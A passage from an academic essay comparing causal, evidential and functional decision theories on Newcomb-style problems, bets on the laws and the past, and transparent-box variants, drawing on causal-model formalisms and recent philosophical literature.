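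Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which advice still seems possible. An agent chooses between two bets. The first loses $100 under one deterministic theory and wins $200 under another, and both theories entail that the agent takes it. A third theory entails that the agent takes the second bet, which pays $100 under that theory and nothing under the other two. Barbara is practically certain of the theory on which the first bet loses, and Ian is practically certain of the one on which it wins. Ian should take the first bet and Barbara shouldn't, so it would be odd to tell them both that decision theory offers no guidance.

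Their own proposal, selective causal decision theory, keeps counterfactuals but ignores some of them. Before comparing acts, the agent sets aside each combination of an act and a state that would break the laws of nature. For each act, it then rescales its probabilities over the remaining states and calculates expected value as CDT does. In Betting on the Past, the only remaining outcome is a $2 win for bet a and a $1 loss for bet b, so the agent takes bet a.

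Sandgren and Williamson think some true counterfactuals give no reason to act. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a claim about the past, and she knows that this claim and the laws of nature together entail that she will not bet on it. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT values the bet at $9,899.90 before she takes her own choice into account as evidence. But if she bets, the only outcome consistent with the laws is that she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if she bet and the claim were true, but they call betting for that reason wishful, because she would be acting as if she could change the laws.

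Boris Kment defends a related rule in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), on which an agent evaluates an option by assuming that the option is compatible with all the facts that the decision doesn't affect. An agent evaluating bet b must then assume that H and L are not both 1, so it expects to lose $1.

In the usual Newcomb problem, no combination of act and prediction is certain to break a law, so the selective theory agrees with CDT and takes both boxes. Its recommendation is less clear when the agent is only 99% sure that the past and the laws settle its choice. Sandgren and Williamson describe three policies without choosing between them. The agent could set an outcome aside only if it is certain that the outcome breaks a law, only if its confidence that the outcome does so passes some threshold, or only if it knows that the outcome does so.

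The choice of threshold matters for Elga's two problems. Suppose again that the agent is 90% confident of the laws. If it requires certainty to set an outcome aside, it sets none aside in the Newcomb problem, which Elga designed to test two-boxing, because keeping its hand down when H = 1 is lawful if L is false. The theory then agrees with CDT, and Elga's dilemma remains. If the threshold is below 90%, the agent sets aside that outcome and also the one in which it raises its hand when H = 0. It then compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for two, and takes one box.

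### Two models that cannot be joined

Gallow wants to keep both intuitive claims, that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. On this theory, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model yields it. One correct model contains the act and whether there is a miracle, and another contains the act and the initial conditions. Intervening on the act doesn't change the other variable in either model, so a CDT agent takes bet a in both of Gallow's cases. No correct model can contain all three variables, because they can't all be fixed independently of one another. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same.

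Gallow has to show that the act doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, even if Lewis is right about what the nearby possibilities are like. The argument covers all the possible worlds that are not too different from the actual one. The actual world contains no miracles, but some of these worlds do, and in them the agent still takes bet a in a slightly different way. Since the presence of a miracle can vary while the act stays the same, the act doesn't determine it.

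Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, doubts the premise. If closeness means similarity, the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so it should be the only world that counts when the agent actually takes bet a.

The theory also avoids Elga's proof. The bet on the laws needs only a model with A and L, and the Newcomb problem needs only a model with A and H. The proof requires a probability for H and L together, which neither model supplies. The drawback is that CDT gives no advice when a payoff depends on both H and L, as it does in Betting on the Past in the form set out above. Gallow accepts this and isn't sure that there is a right answer. If someone takes bet b and wins $1, one can say that bet a would have paid $10. One can also say that taking bet a would have required a different past or a broken law, so it would have paid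 nothing.

Schwarz asks how an agent could be required to accept a bet on the laws and then a bet on the past, but have no guidance about a single deal that pays the sum of the two. A reply under his post, which appears to be Gallow's, compares two bets that one takes by flipping a coin. One pays $1 if the coin doesn't land heads, the other pays $1 if it doesn't land tails, and each costs 50 cents. Both are reasonable, but a bet that the coin will land neither way is hopeless. This shows that a bet that two things are both true can be worse than a bet on either one, but it doesn't answer Schwarz, because his deal adds the payoffs of the two bets. Someone who took both coin bets on one flip would pay $1 and collect exactly $1, which is the sum of what the bets are worth separately.

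Schwarz also expects two correct partial models to fit into a larger one. The reply is that overlapping variables may need a new kind of model, which nobody has yet developed. But Schwarz points out that if such a model let the agent intervene on its act, the result would have to contain a different past, a broken law or an impossible combination of values.

### Probabilities that change during deliberation

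In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) defends CDT by questioning Elga's use of the same probabilities in both problems. As an agent comes to favour an act, it becomes more confident that it will perform that act, and so more confident that a good predictor foresaw it. The payoffs can therefore change the agent's probabilities by the time it acts.

In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken is 75% confident that she will stay rather than take the free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans towards staying, which makes staying look even better. If she instead faces a Newcomb problem in which going always brings an extra $5, she goes, and grows confident that the predictor foresaw that. Her final probabilities differ between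 the two problems even though she starts from the same ones. Fusco argues that Elga's agent can likewise start from one set of probabilities, affirm the laws in one problem and take both boxes in the other.

If the agent faces both problems at once, its winnings from the two are added together, and taking both boxes is no longer guaranteed to be better. If t is $1,000, Fusco's agent can raise its hand if affirming the laws pays $2,000, but not if it pays $100.

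Her example works because the predictor's forecast can stay the same when the woman supposes the other act. The bet on the laws is harder. Suppose deliberation has made the agent certain that it will raise its hand, and it is 90% confident of the laws. It must then be at least 90% confident that H = 1. Now it supposes that it keeps its hand down. A lowered hand, H = 1 and L = 1 can't all hold together, so if H = 1 keeps its probability, L = 0 must have a probability of at least 90% under that supposition. Denying the laws then looks at least as good as affirming them.

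To prefer affirming the laws, the agent has to suppose that the past would have been different if it had kept its hand down, but in the Newcomb problem CDT requires it to suppose that the past would have been the same. Letting the probabilities change during deliberation doesn't remove this conflict, because the first three steps of Elga's proof apply to whatever probabilities the agent ends up with. Fusco accepts that the impossible combinations have zero probability on either supposition. She leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different because the practical question doesn't seem to her to depend on it, but in the bet on the laws it does depend on it.

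## A predictor that reads the decision rule

In Ahmed's bets, the whole past and the laws of nature fixed the agent's act. Newcomb's predictor uses only the agent's disposition. In the earlier model, that disposition stayed fixed when the agent supposed a different act. The agent can also suppose a different disposition and ask what it would have won if the predictor had read a different decision rule.

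### Changing the rule instead of the act

Let F be the agent's decision rule and o its observation, which is the same for everyone in Newcomb's problem. The equations become:

A = F(o)

P = F(o) if N = 0, and the other value if N = 1

The winnings W depend on A and P as before, and N is 1 with probability 1%. F is a mechanism variable because its value is the function that sets A. The predictor reads this function, so F also appears in the equation for P.

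The intervention do(F = g) gives the agent the rule g and leaves the other equations unchanged, so the act A and the prediction P both depend on g. If g prescribes one box, the agent takes one box and the predictor expects this 99% of the time, so the expected winnings are $990,000. If g prescribes both boxes, the expected winnings are $11,000. Intervening on the act instead gave a one-boxer expected winnings of $991,000 for taking both boxes, because the prediction still depended on the agent's original disposition.

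EDT gets the same two sums by conditioning on the act, which means dividing by the act's probability. Setting do(F = g) involves no such division, so an agent that is certain of its own rule can still evaluate the alternative. Suppose it picks the rule with the larger sum. Whichever rule it starts out certain of, it calculates $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes one box. If it started out certain that it takes both, this contradicts its starting point. An agent that chooses this way can therefore hold the model without contradiction only if it takes one box, the reverse of the earlier result for an agent that intervenes on its act.

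The model passes the first two tests. It contains no loops, and when we suppose that the agent has the rule it already has, the model returns the actual prediction and winnings.

The agent still needs abduction, the first step of the three-step method. Suppose a technician tells the agent, before it chooses, that a loose cable in the predictor's scanner swapped the two readings, so the agent knows that N = 1. If the agent's rule prescribed one box, the predictor would have expected two and left the box empty, and the agent would get $0. If the rule prescribed both, the box would be full and the agent would get $1,001,000. (This assumes the predictor forecast what the rule prescribes for an agent that has heard about the cable.) An agent that skipped abduction and kept the original 1% probability that N = 1 would take one box and get nothing. If r is the probability that N = 1 given the evidence,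 taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000(1 − r) and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000r + $1,000. One box is better as long as r is below 49.95%.

### Two models of the same error

Now suppose there was no technician, and the agent took one box and found the million. By abduction, we infer that its rule prescribed one box and that N = 0. If N = 0 would also hold had the rule been to take both boxes, the predictor would have read that rule correctly too, and the agent would have won $1,000.

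This answer assumes that one error term covers every rule. A modeller could instead use two independent terms, each equal to 1 with probability 1%. N₁ is 1 if the predictor would misread a rule that prescribes one box, and N₂ is 1 if it would misread a rule that prescribes both. Finding the million shows that N₁ = 0 but gives no information about N₂. If the agent's rule had prescribed both boxes, it would have had a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, an expected value of $11,000.

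The table gives the expected winnings from taking both boxes for an agent whose actual rule is to take one.

| What the agent has found | Different act, same rule | Different rule, shared error | Different rule, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $991,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| The million | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| An empty box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The two error models agree on every intervention on the rule, the act or both, because each rule has a 1% chance of being misread in either model. Assigning rules to agents at random and recording the predictions would therefore not distinguish the models. As in the earlier example with one biased coin or two, the modeller has to know what causes the errors. A loose cable that swaps the readings on 1% of days affects whichever rule the scanner reads that day, so the error is shared. If the scanner instead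 misreads certain unusual brain patterns, it might misread the pattern this agent has, the pattern it would have had as a two-boxer, or both.

The two error terms could also be correlated to any degree. The correlation hardly matters for an agent that found the million. Even if the two errors never occurred together, its expected winnings under the other rule would be only about $11,101. For an agent that took one box and found it empty, expected winnings under the other rule could be anything from $1,000 to $1,001,000, and no experiment on rules and acts would narrow that range.

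Yudkowsky and Soares represent whether the predictor is accurate with a single variable, so they use the shared-error model. Their recommendation would be the same with separate errors, since the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses before it learns anything about the box. The difference could matter to an agent that saw the prediction first and inferred the error from it.

### Mechanised causal graphs

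MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) developed a general notation for models of this kind in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A mechanised causal graph has two levels. The lower level contains ordinary variables such as the act, the prediction and the winnings. Each of them has exactly one mechanism variable above it, whose value sets the ordinary variable's probability distribution given its other direct causes. The mechanism of the act is the decision rule F, and the mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's method of forecasting.

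In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule F to the mechanism of the prediction. The rule therefore affects the winnings through both the act and the prediction. A separate variable for the agent's predisposition is unnecessary because F already represents it.

The graph makes it possible to write three decision theories as three questions about one model. Let O be what the agent observes before it acts. Each theory chooses the option with the highest value of its formula:

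- EDT: E[W | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[W | do(A = a), O = o]
- FDT: E[W | do(F = f)]

As before, EDT takes one box and CDT takes both. EDT conditions on the act, which gives information about the rule and therefore about the prediction. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from F to A, so the prediction stays the same. FDT intervenes on F, which changes the winnings through both the act and the prediction, so it takes one box.

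MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT that evaluates rules instead of acts and whose arrows can stand for logical as well as physical dependence. The formula also leaves out the observation, so an agent that follows it chooses the whole rule by its average result, without first narrowing the possibilities to those that fit what it has seen. The agent can still respond to news about a loose cable, because a rule can prescribe taking both boxes after such news and one box otherwise.

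A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, and it can either condition on observations or choose a whole rule without conditioning on them, which gives six theories. All of them except ordinary CDT take one box in Newcomb's problem, including the version of CDT that evaluates rules. The logical arrows make no difference here, because the predictor physically examines the rule. A causal decision theorist can therefore take one box in this problem by intervening on the rule instead of the act, without a new idea of causation.

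The two interventions also correspond to different experiments. The coin-toss experiment estimates the effect of an act. To estimate the effect of a rule, an experimenter would assign rules at random and then let the predictor examine them, so the predictor would still be right 99% of the time. No comparable experiment exists yet for logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem, because nobody can say how an agent would find out what the theory's formula requires.

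### Where the predictor looked

An agent could use either intervention, so it needs a reason to treat one variable rather than another as its choice. *Decision theory* (Salamon, 2009) compares three candidates. The first is the act, and an agent that considers altering only its act takes both boxes, as in CDT. The second is the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its inputs and outputs. If the predictor scanned this circuitry, different innards would have produced a different prediction, so the agent takes one box. The third is the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry carries out, and considering changes to that output also leads the agent to take one box.

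The second and third candidates can lead to different choices when nobody scans the agent. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose the other player cannot examine the agent but may be running the same algorithm. An agent that considers counterfactual changes to its own circuitry defects, because its circuitry has no physical effect on the other player. An agent that considers counterfactual changes to the algorithm's output cooperates if it thinks the two players are likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

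A reply under Salamon's post explains that altering the innards means cutting the links from whatever produced the agent's circuitry. The agent must then treat its circuitry as uncorrelated with everything the circuitry doesn't physically cause. The answer therefore depends on what the predictor examined. Suppose a gene shapes the agent's rule, and the predictor tests for the gene without examining the rule. Under do(F = g), neither the gene nor the prediction changes, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000, even if this predictor has the same 99% record as one that reads F.

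Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often don't specify whether the prediction is based on the agent's decision rule or on the rule's causes. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version in which the predictor is a psychologist who may know of a gene that predetermines the choice, or may have studied the agent's childhood or Rorschach responses. For an agent that intervenes on its act, these cases are all the same problem. An agent that intervenes on its rule has to ask whether the psychologist's evidence came from the rule or from its causes.

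Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory, rates each act by the causal effects of being the kind of agent that takes it. It recommends taking one box, based on a graph in which the prediction depends on the policy. One objection is that agents choose acts, not what kind of agent to be. Barnett replies that a policy is only a list of problems with an act for each, so anyone who can choose an act in one problem can choose among the policies that contain that choice. This is right about the agent's policy from now on, but a two-boxer can accept it and still say that the predictor read the agent's earlier policy. For Barnett, choosing to take one box also means choosing to have been an agent that does so.

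For this to work, the policy has to be a state that the agent is in before it acts, as the disposition T was. The policy also must not cover too many acts, as an example that Barnett adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows. Someone can buy a gym membership for $600 that is worth $550 to them. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off, and the buyer can't remember whether they did. If p is the probability that they preregistered, the expected value of signing up is $100p − $50, so they should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. But the best policy for both years is to preregister and then sign up. An agent that intervened on a policy covering both acts would therefore sign up even if it thought it probably hadn't preregistered. Barnett avoids this by letting the policy variable cover only the present act, on the grounds that an agent who is really uncertain about a past act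 must treat that act as independent of the policy it is now choosing.

### Deciding as a cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, after defending the opposite view for decades. He separates the act from the decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that lead the agent to act. If the predictor responds to the decision situation, that situation is a common cause of the act and the prediction. An agent that counts all the effects of its decision will then decide to take one box. A graph that leaves out the decision situation needs an arrow from the act to the prediction, which looks like backward causation, but Spohn holds that the arrow only reflects the omitted common cause.

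His idea is easier to accept in Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. Anyone who puts off the decision until noon has no reason to drink. But suppose the person decides before midnight to drink, and deciding includes refusing to reconsider. The decision then causes both the payment and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness.

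Ellery Eells had proposed a different common cause for Newcomb's problem in 1982, an unknown factor that influences the decision situation and the prediction separately. An agent that knows its own decision situation learns nothing more about this factor from its act, so it should take both boxes. The gene case has the same structure. Eells and Spohn therefore disagree partly about what the predictor responded to, and both answers are consistent with CDT.

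Spohn's account also has to explain how a decision can affect a prediction when the agent seems to begin deciding only in front of the boxes, after the predictor has finished. He answers that the agent may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If the agent was already committed when the predictor looked, its later deliberation only revealed the commitment and did not cause the prediction. If it wasn't committed, the decision came too late. The intervention do(F = g) does not remove this difficulty, because it also concerns a rule that the agent already had when the predictor examined it.

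### How much the prediction responds

Sjölander quantifies this dependence in a model of Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision theory affects its act and may also affect the prediction, as it would if the predictor could observe brain activity that depends on how the agent reasons. The predictor also uses facts such as age, sex and education, which may influence the decision theory. Sjölander ranks decision theories by what people would win on average if a policy-maker could get everyone to adopt each one, so he is comparing the results of intervening on the decision theory.

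In this model, CDT and Sjölander's personal decision theory take both boxes, while EDT takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two boxes when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT gives higher average winnings if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. If the predictor reads the rule and errs 1% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and EDT wins $979,000 more on average. Sjölander had proved that personal decision theory does best when a decision theory affects winnings only through the act, but the proof doesn't apply here because the theory also affects the prediction.

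EDT's recommendation depends instead on how much the predictions differ between people who take both boxes and people who take one. This difference can be large even when Δ is zero. Suppose the predictor bases its predictions only on education, and education strongly influences which decision theory people follow. EDT agents will take one box because choices correlate strongly with predictions, but if everyone switched to CDT, the predictions would stay the same and average winnings would rise by $1,000.

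The best rule may also be random. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's rule twice and expects two-boxing only if both runs result in it. If the rule takes both boxes with probability p, the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p². By Sjölander's condition, the mixture is best when this probability changes with p at a rate equal to the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Here, 2p = 0.001, so p = 0.0005. This mixture earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

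In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent that searches over such random rules. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. The agent can hold a set of probability distributions without assigning weights to them, and it rates each option by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set.

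In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, reads p and expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor therefore expects one box exactly as often as the agent takes it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 ignores p. The agent's expected winnings in dollars are

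11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The coefficient of p is zero at α = 0.55, where every p has an expected payoff of $5.50. The agent should always take one box if the accuracy is higher than that and always take both if it is lower. The threshold is higher than the usual 0.5005 because the small prize is a tenth of the large one instead of a thousandth.

The programmed agent chose the best rule at the accuracies tested, and its average winnings over 1,000 episodes matched the calculated optimum, which was the only baseline. Aryal and colleagues say their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they ran no CDT or EDT agent on this problem, and they acknowledge that EDT would also take one box. They used the Bayesian agents only in other tests, which involved repeated choices between two sources of random rewards.

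The agent didn't learn anything in the Newcomb test either, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. When the environment is fully known, the worst case is the same as the expected value, so infra-Bayesianism's distinctive worst-case reasoning made no difference. The result confirms that an agent can find the best rule if it knows how the prediction depends on the rule. Learning this from experience is harder. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Bell and others that agents which learn the values of acts can settle only on ratifiable policies, those that still look best to an agent that expects to follow them. Such agents may never reach the best policy.

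### The procedure among its own options

In the infra-Bayesian experiment, the predictor received the number p but not the search by which the agent compared rules and produced p. Spohn's model has a similar gap. It includes a variable for the agent's present decision situation, and the agent is certain of its value. Because this variable is only one part of the model the agent is using, its value can't be the whole model. Spohn uses a reduced version instead, and thinks any model of an agent reflecting on itself faces this difficulty.

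Yudkowsky and Soares examine a case in which the predictor reads the procedure the agent uses to compare rules. They consider a variant of their theory, FDT′, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function. This is meant to avoid asking what would happen if a fixed function had a different output. The agent goes through a list of functions, works out how much it would win with each, and copies the output of the best one. The function that does all this, d, is not on its own list.

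They object that the predictor forecast the output of d. If the agent only imagines running some other function f, the prediction of d need not match what f does. The agent also has to imagine that everyone who predicted d did so as if d behaved like f. Since d is a fixed function, this may again mean supposing that d has an output it cannot have, which is what FDT′ was designed to avoid.

The objection doesn't hold if the predictor scans whatever program it finds in the agent. If the agent had contained f, the scan would have shown f, so no function has to return an impossible output. Let f₁ always take one box and f₂ always take both. FDT′ calculates expected payoffs of $990,000 for f₁ and $11,000 for f₂, so it copies f₁. A predictor that scans d can work out that the agent will take one box, so the agent does as well as it expected.

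But this depends on the predictor reading d as well as it reads f₁. Suppose it reads simple programs perfectly but guesses at random on programs as complicated as d. FDT′ still calculates $1,000,000 for f₁ and $1,000 for f₂, so it copies f₁ again. Because the predictor is guessing, the agent can expect only $500,000, compared with $501,000 if it had taken both boxes. FDT′ compared the values of being f₁ and being f₂, which differ from the values of being d and producing the same acts. It also fails the consistency test, because "suppose I take one box" returns $1,000,000 even though the agent does take one box and can expect only half that.

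One could try adding d to its own list, but if d evaluated itself by running itself, it would have to run itself again inside that run, and so on without end. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can contain a full description of itself, but that description doesn't supply the program's output. If d could find its own value in some other way, the only consistent answer with the ordinary predictor would be that d takes one box and is worth $990,000, which ties with f₁. If d took both boxes, it would be worth $11,000, but then it would have copied f₁ and taken one box, which is a contradiction. With the predictor that guesses, d would correctly value itself at $500,000 and f₁ at $1,000,000, so it would copy f₁ as before.

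Putting the procedure d on the list therefore lets the agent forecast its own winnings, but doesn't let it make the comparison it needs between d taking one box (worth $500,000) and d taking both (worth $501,000). The list can't contain "d with the other output", because a function with a different output is a different function.

FDT therefore supposes directly that the same function has another output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory theory of such suppositions, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison is less helpful for an agent that already knows what its function returns than for one that hasn't worked it out, because mathematicians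 can take both possibilities seriously only while the conjecture is unresolved.

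## A prediction the agent can see before choosing

In the Newcomb problems so far, the agent chose without knowing the prediction. In the transparent-box version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, so it knows whether the million is there. The predictor fills the box by the same rule as before, so a full box means that P = 1 and an empty one means that P = 2.

The agent may now see the box either full or empty, so its decision rule F must specify an act for each case. With two possible acts in each case, there are four deterministic rules.

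### Four rules

Suppose the predictor never errs, so that P = A. What the agent sees depends on P, so its act is A = F(P). Combining the two equations gives

P = F(P)

A forecast that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because it is still correct after the agent sees it and responds. We can find the fixed points by trying both forecasts on each rule.

| Rule | Act if full (P = 1) | Act if empty (P = 2) | Correct forecasts | Winnings |
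|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1 | 1 | P = 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both | 2 | 2 | P = 2 | $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | 1 | 2 | P = 1 or P = 2 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 2 | 1 | None | None |

If an agent takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't, the predictor will be right whether it fills the box or leaves it empty, and the description of the problem doesn't settle which it does. If an agent instead takes both boxes when it sees the million and one when it doesn't, the predictor will be wrong either way, so the agent can't consistently believe that it is facing a reliable predictor.

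### Equations in a loop

P depends on A and A depends on P, so the equations form a loop. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, worked out how structural causal models behave when they contain loops. In such a model, an intervention can destroy a solution or create one. One of their examples has three variables, with E₁, E₂ and E₃ as independent, normally distributed background variables:

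X₁ = X₂ + E₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + E₂

X₃ = −X₁ + E₃

Substituting the equation for X₃ into the one for X₂ gives X₂ = E₂ + E₃, which then determines X₁ and X₃, so the model has exactly one solution. After do(X₃ = 1), the remaining equations can both hold only if E₁ + E₂ = −1, which has probability zero. Setting X₂ to 1 as well makes the model solvable again.

Interventions can also create solutions in the transparent-box problem. The equations have no solution for an agent that takes both boxes if it sees the million and one box if it doesn't. But do(A = 1) deletes A = F(P), which leaves P = 1 and winnings of $1,000,000, and do(A = 2) leaves P = 2 and winnings of $1,000. The three-step method can't start here, because abduction infers the background variables from an actual case, and this agent's equations don't allow one.

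A model with loops gives a single probability distribution only if its equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the background variables, except settings with a total probability of zero. For counterfactuals, the equations must also meet this condition after the intervention. Bongers and colleagues represent counterfactuals with a twin model, which has two copies of the equations and one shared set of background variables.

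Allowing the predictor to err makes the problem worse, because both rules that depend on the box's contents can then have no solution. Let N = 1 with 1% probability and N = 0 otherwise, and let P equal A when N = 0 and the other value when N = 1. The rule "both if full, one if empty" has no solution when N = 0 and two when N = 1. The rule "one if full, both if empty" now has two solutions when N = 0 and none when N = 1. Only "always one box" and "always both" have exactly one solution for each value of N.

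### Forecasting the response to a full box

One remedy, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, is to forbid agents from following rules that would falsify the prediction. With a perfect predictor, this excludes the rule that has no solution but still allows "one if full, both if empty", which has two solutions. The ban is also artificial, since nothing about the boxes would prevent an agent from following the forbidden rule.

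MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the predictor forecasts. It fills the box if it expects that the agent would take one box *on seeing the million*. If F(1) is the act that the rule prescribes for a full box, the equations become

P = F(1) if N = 0, and the other value if N = 1

A = F(P)

The prediction no longer depends on the act. This removes the loop, so every rule has exactly one solution for each value of N.

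| Rule | Winnings, perfect predictor | Expected winnings, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Always both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $10,010 |

With a perfect predictor, an agent that follows "both if full, one if empty" finds the box empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. P = 2 now means that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the forecast was correct even though the agent took one box.

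MacDermott and colleagues propose, as a general principle, that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. Forecasting the agent's response to one particular observation is a special case. A modeller can then let the prediction depend on the rule, and the decision depend on the prediction, in any way without creating a loop.

They add that the original difficulty arises even without assuming backward causation. Suppose someone makes only a claim about frequencies, that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where it takes both. An agent that takes both boxes if the box is full and one if it is empty makes this claim false, because whenever this agent takes one box, the box is empty.

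### After seeing the million

In the repaired problem, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes when the agent sees the million. The agent already knows the prediction, so even under EDT the choice provides no further evidence about it, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. FDT doesn't condition on what the agent has seen, so it still recommends taking one box.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent following CDT or EDT would regret this in advance. If it could commit before the prediction to taking only one box when it sees that both are full, its expected winnings would rise from $11,000 to $990,010. To act the same way without such a commitment, the agent has to choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on its observation. If it supposes that it follows a rule but then conditions on the box being full, taking both boxes is again better by $1,000.

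Pearl's three steps update on the evidence before applying the intervention, and that order leads to an odd result here. Suppose an agent sees the million and is certain that its rule is to take one box in this case. It infers that N = 0, meaning the predictor read its rule correctly. Had its rule been "always both", the predictor would have read that correctly too and the agent would have won $1,000, so the agent is content with its rule.

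Suppose the agent is certain that its rule is to take both boxes when it sees the million. It infers that N = 1. Had its rule been to take one box from a full pair, the predictor would have misread that rule as well and left the box empty, so the agent would have won at most $1,000 instead of $1,001,000. This agent therefore also prefers the rule it has. Separate error terms for the two rules would raise its estimate for the alternative to $990,010, still less than $1,001,000. An agent that evaluates rules by the three steps *after* looking can therefore hold a consistent model of the predictor whichever rule it has, and the method doesn't help it choose between them.

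### Doing the opposite

An agent that follows the rule of falsifying every forecast is an example of what Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls a counterpredictive device, which takes in a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite. Her example is a box with two lights that flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green if the prediction is "red". Such a device is simple to build and entirely deterministic. In 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future of a deterministic universe from complete knowledge of its state. Even this intelligence would predict wrongly if it had to reveal its prediction to the device.

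Part of Ismael's solution is that determinism doesn't guarantee that such an intelligence could exist inside the universe. The laws fix a future event only given the *total* state of the world, and however many facts a being inside the world collects, it can't use them to rule out something else that would affect the outcome. The prediction also helps cause what the device does. To predict the light, the predictor has to work out what it will predict, and once it has done so it must change its prediction. A predictor that keeps its prediction hidden doesn't have this problem.

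In the transparent-box case, a predictor that has read the agent's rule, "both if full, one if empty", can work out exactly how the agent will respond to each forecast. It still can't display a correct one, so the failure isn't due to a lack of information.

Ismael compares the device with a time-travel puzzle from the philosopher John Earman. A rocket will fire a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if a sensor detects the returning probe. So the rocket fires if and only if it doesn't fire. Consistent histories exist, but each needs some accident, such as a faulty sensor, and the accident must trace back to the initial conditions of the universe. Ismael thinks it would be surprising if ordinary deterministic physics, without time travel, needed such restrictions. Banning an agent's rule to protect a predictor's record is much the same kind of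 restriction.

Some questions also can't be answered wrongly, such as "What answer are you about to give?", so whoever replies can pick the answer whose effects they prefer. In the original problem, either prediction would be correct for an agent that follows "one if full, both if empty", so the predictor can choose whether the agent leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. Ismael believes that people are in the same position with their own decisions. Whatever they decide, it will be true that they decided it, so they don't need evidence about what they will do before deciding.

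### Forecasts that are probabilities

A predictor that must name an act can't be right about an agent that always does the opposite of what it hears predicted, but a predictor that announces a probability sometimes can. Let r be the announced probability that the agent takes one box, and let g(r) be the probability that it does so after hearing r. The forecast is correct if g(r) = r. Suppose the agent works against the forecast by taking one box with probability 1 − r. The forecast is then correct only if r = 1 − r, so r must be one half. An agent that hears this forecast takes one box with probability one half, as predicted.

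A correct forecast exists whenever the agent's response g(r) is continuous in the forecast r. The difference g(r) − r is at least 0 at r = 0 and at most 0 at r = 1, so it must equal 0 for some r from 0 to 1.

An agent can make every forecast wrong by responding abruptly. Suppose it always takes one box if r, the forecast probability that it will do so, is at most one half, and always takes both if r is higher. Any forecast up to one half is then too low, and any forecast above one half is too high. Smoothing the response even slightly makes a correct forecast possible again. For example, if g, the agent's actual probability of taking one box, falls in a straight line from 1 at r = 0.49 to 0 at r = 0.51, a forecast of one half is correct.

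The forecast is consistent, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to fill the box. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the predictor's decision will match the agent's choice only half the time. The predictor does even worse if it tosses its own coin and lets the agent see the result, because an agent that takes both boxes when the box is full and one when it is empty will contradict the prediction every time.

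### Reflective oracles

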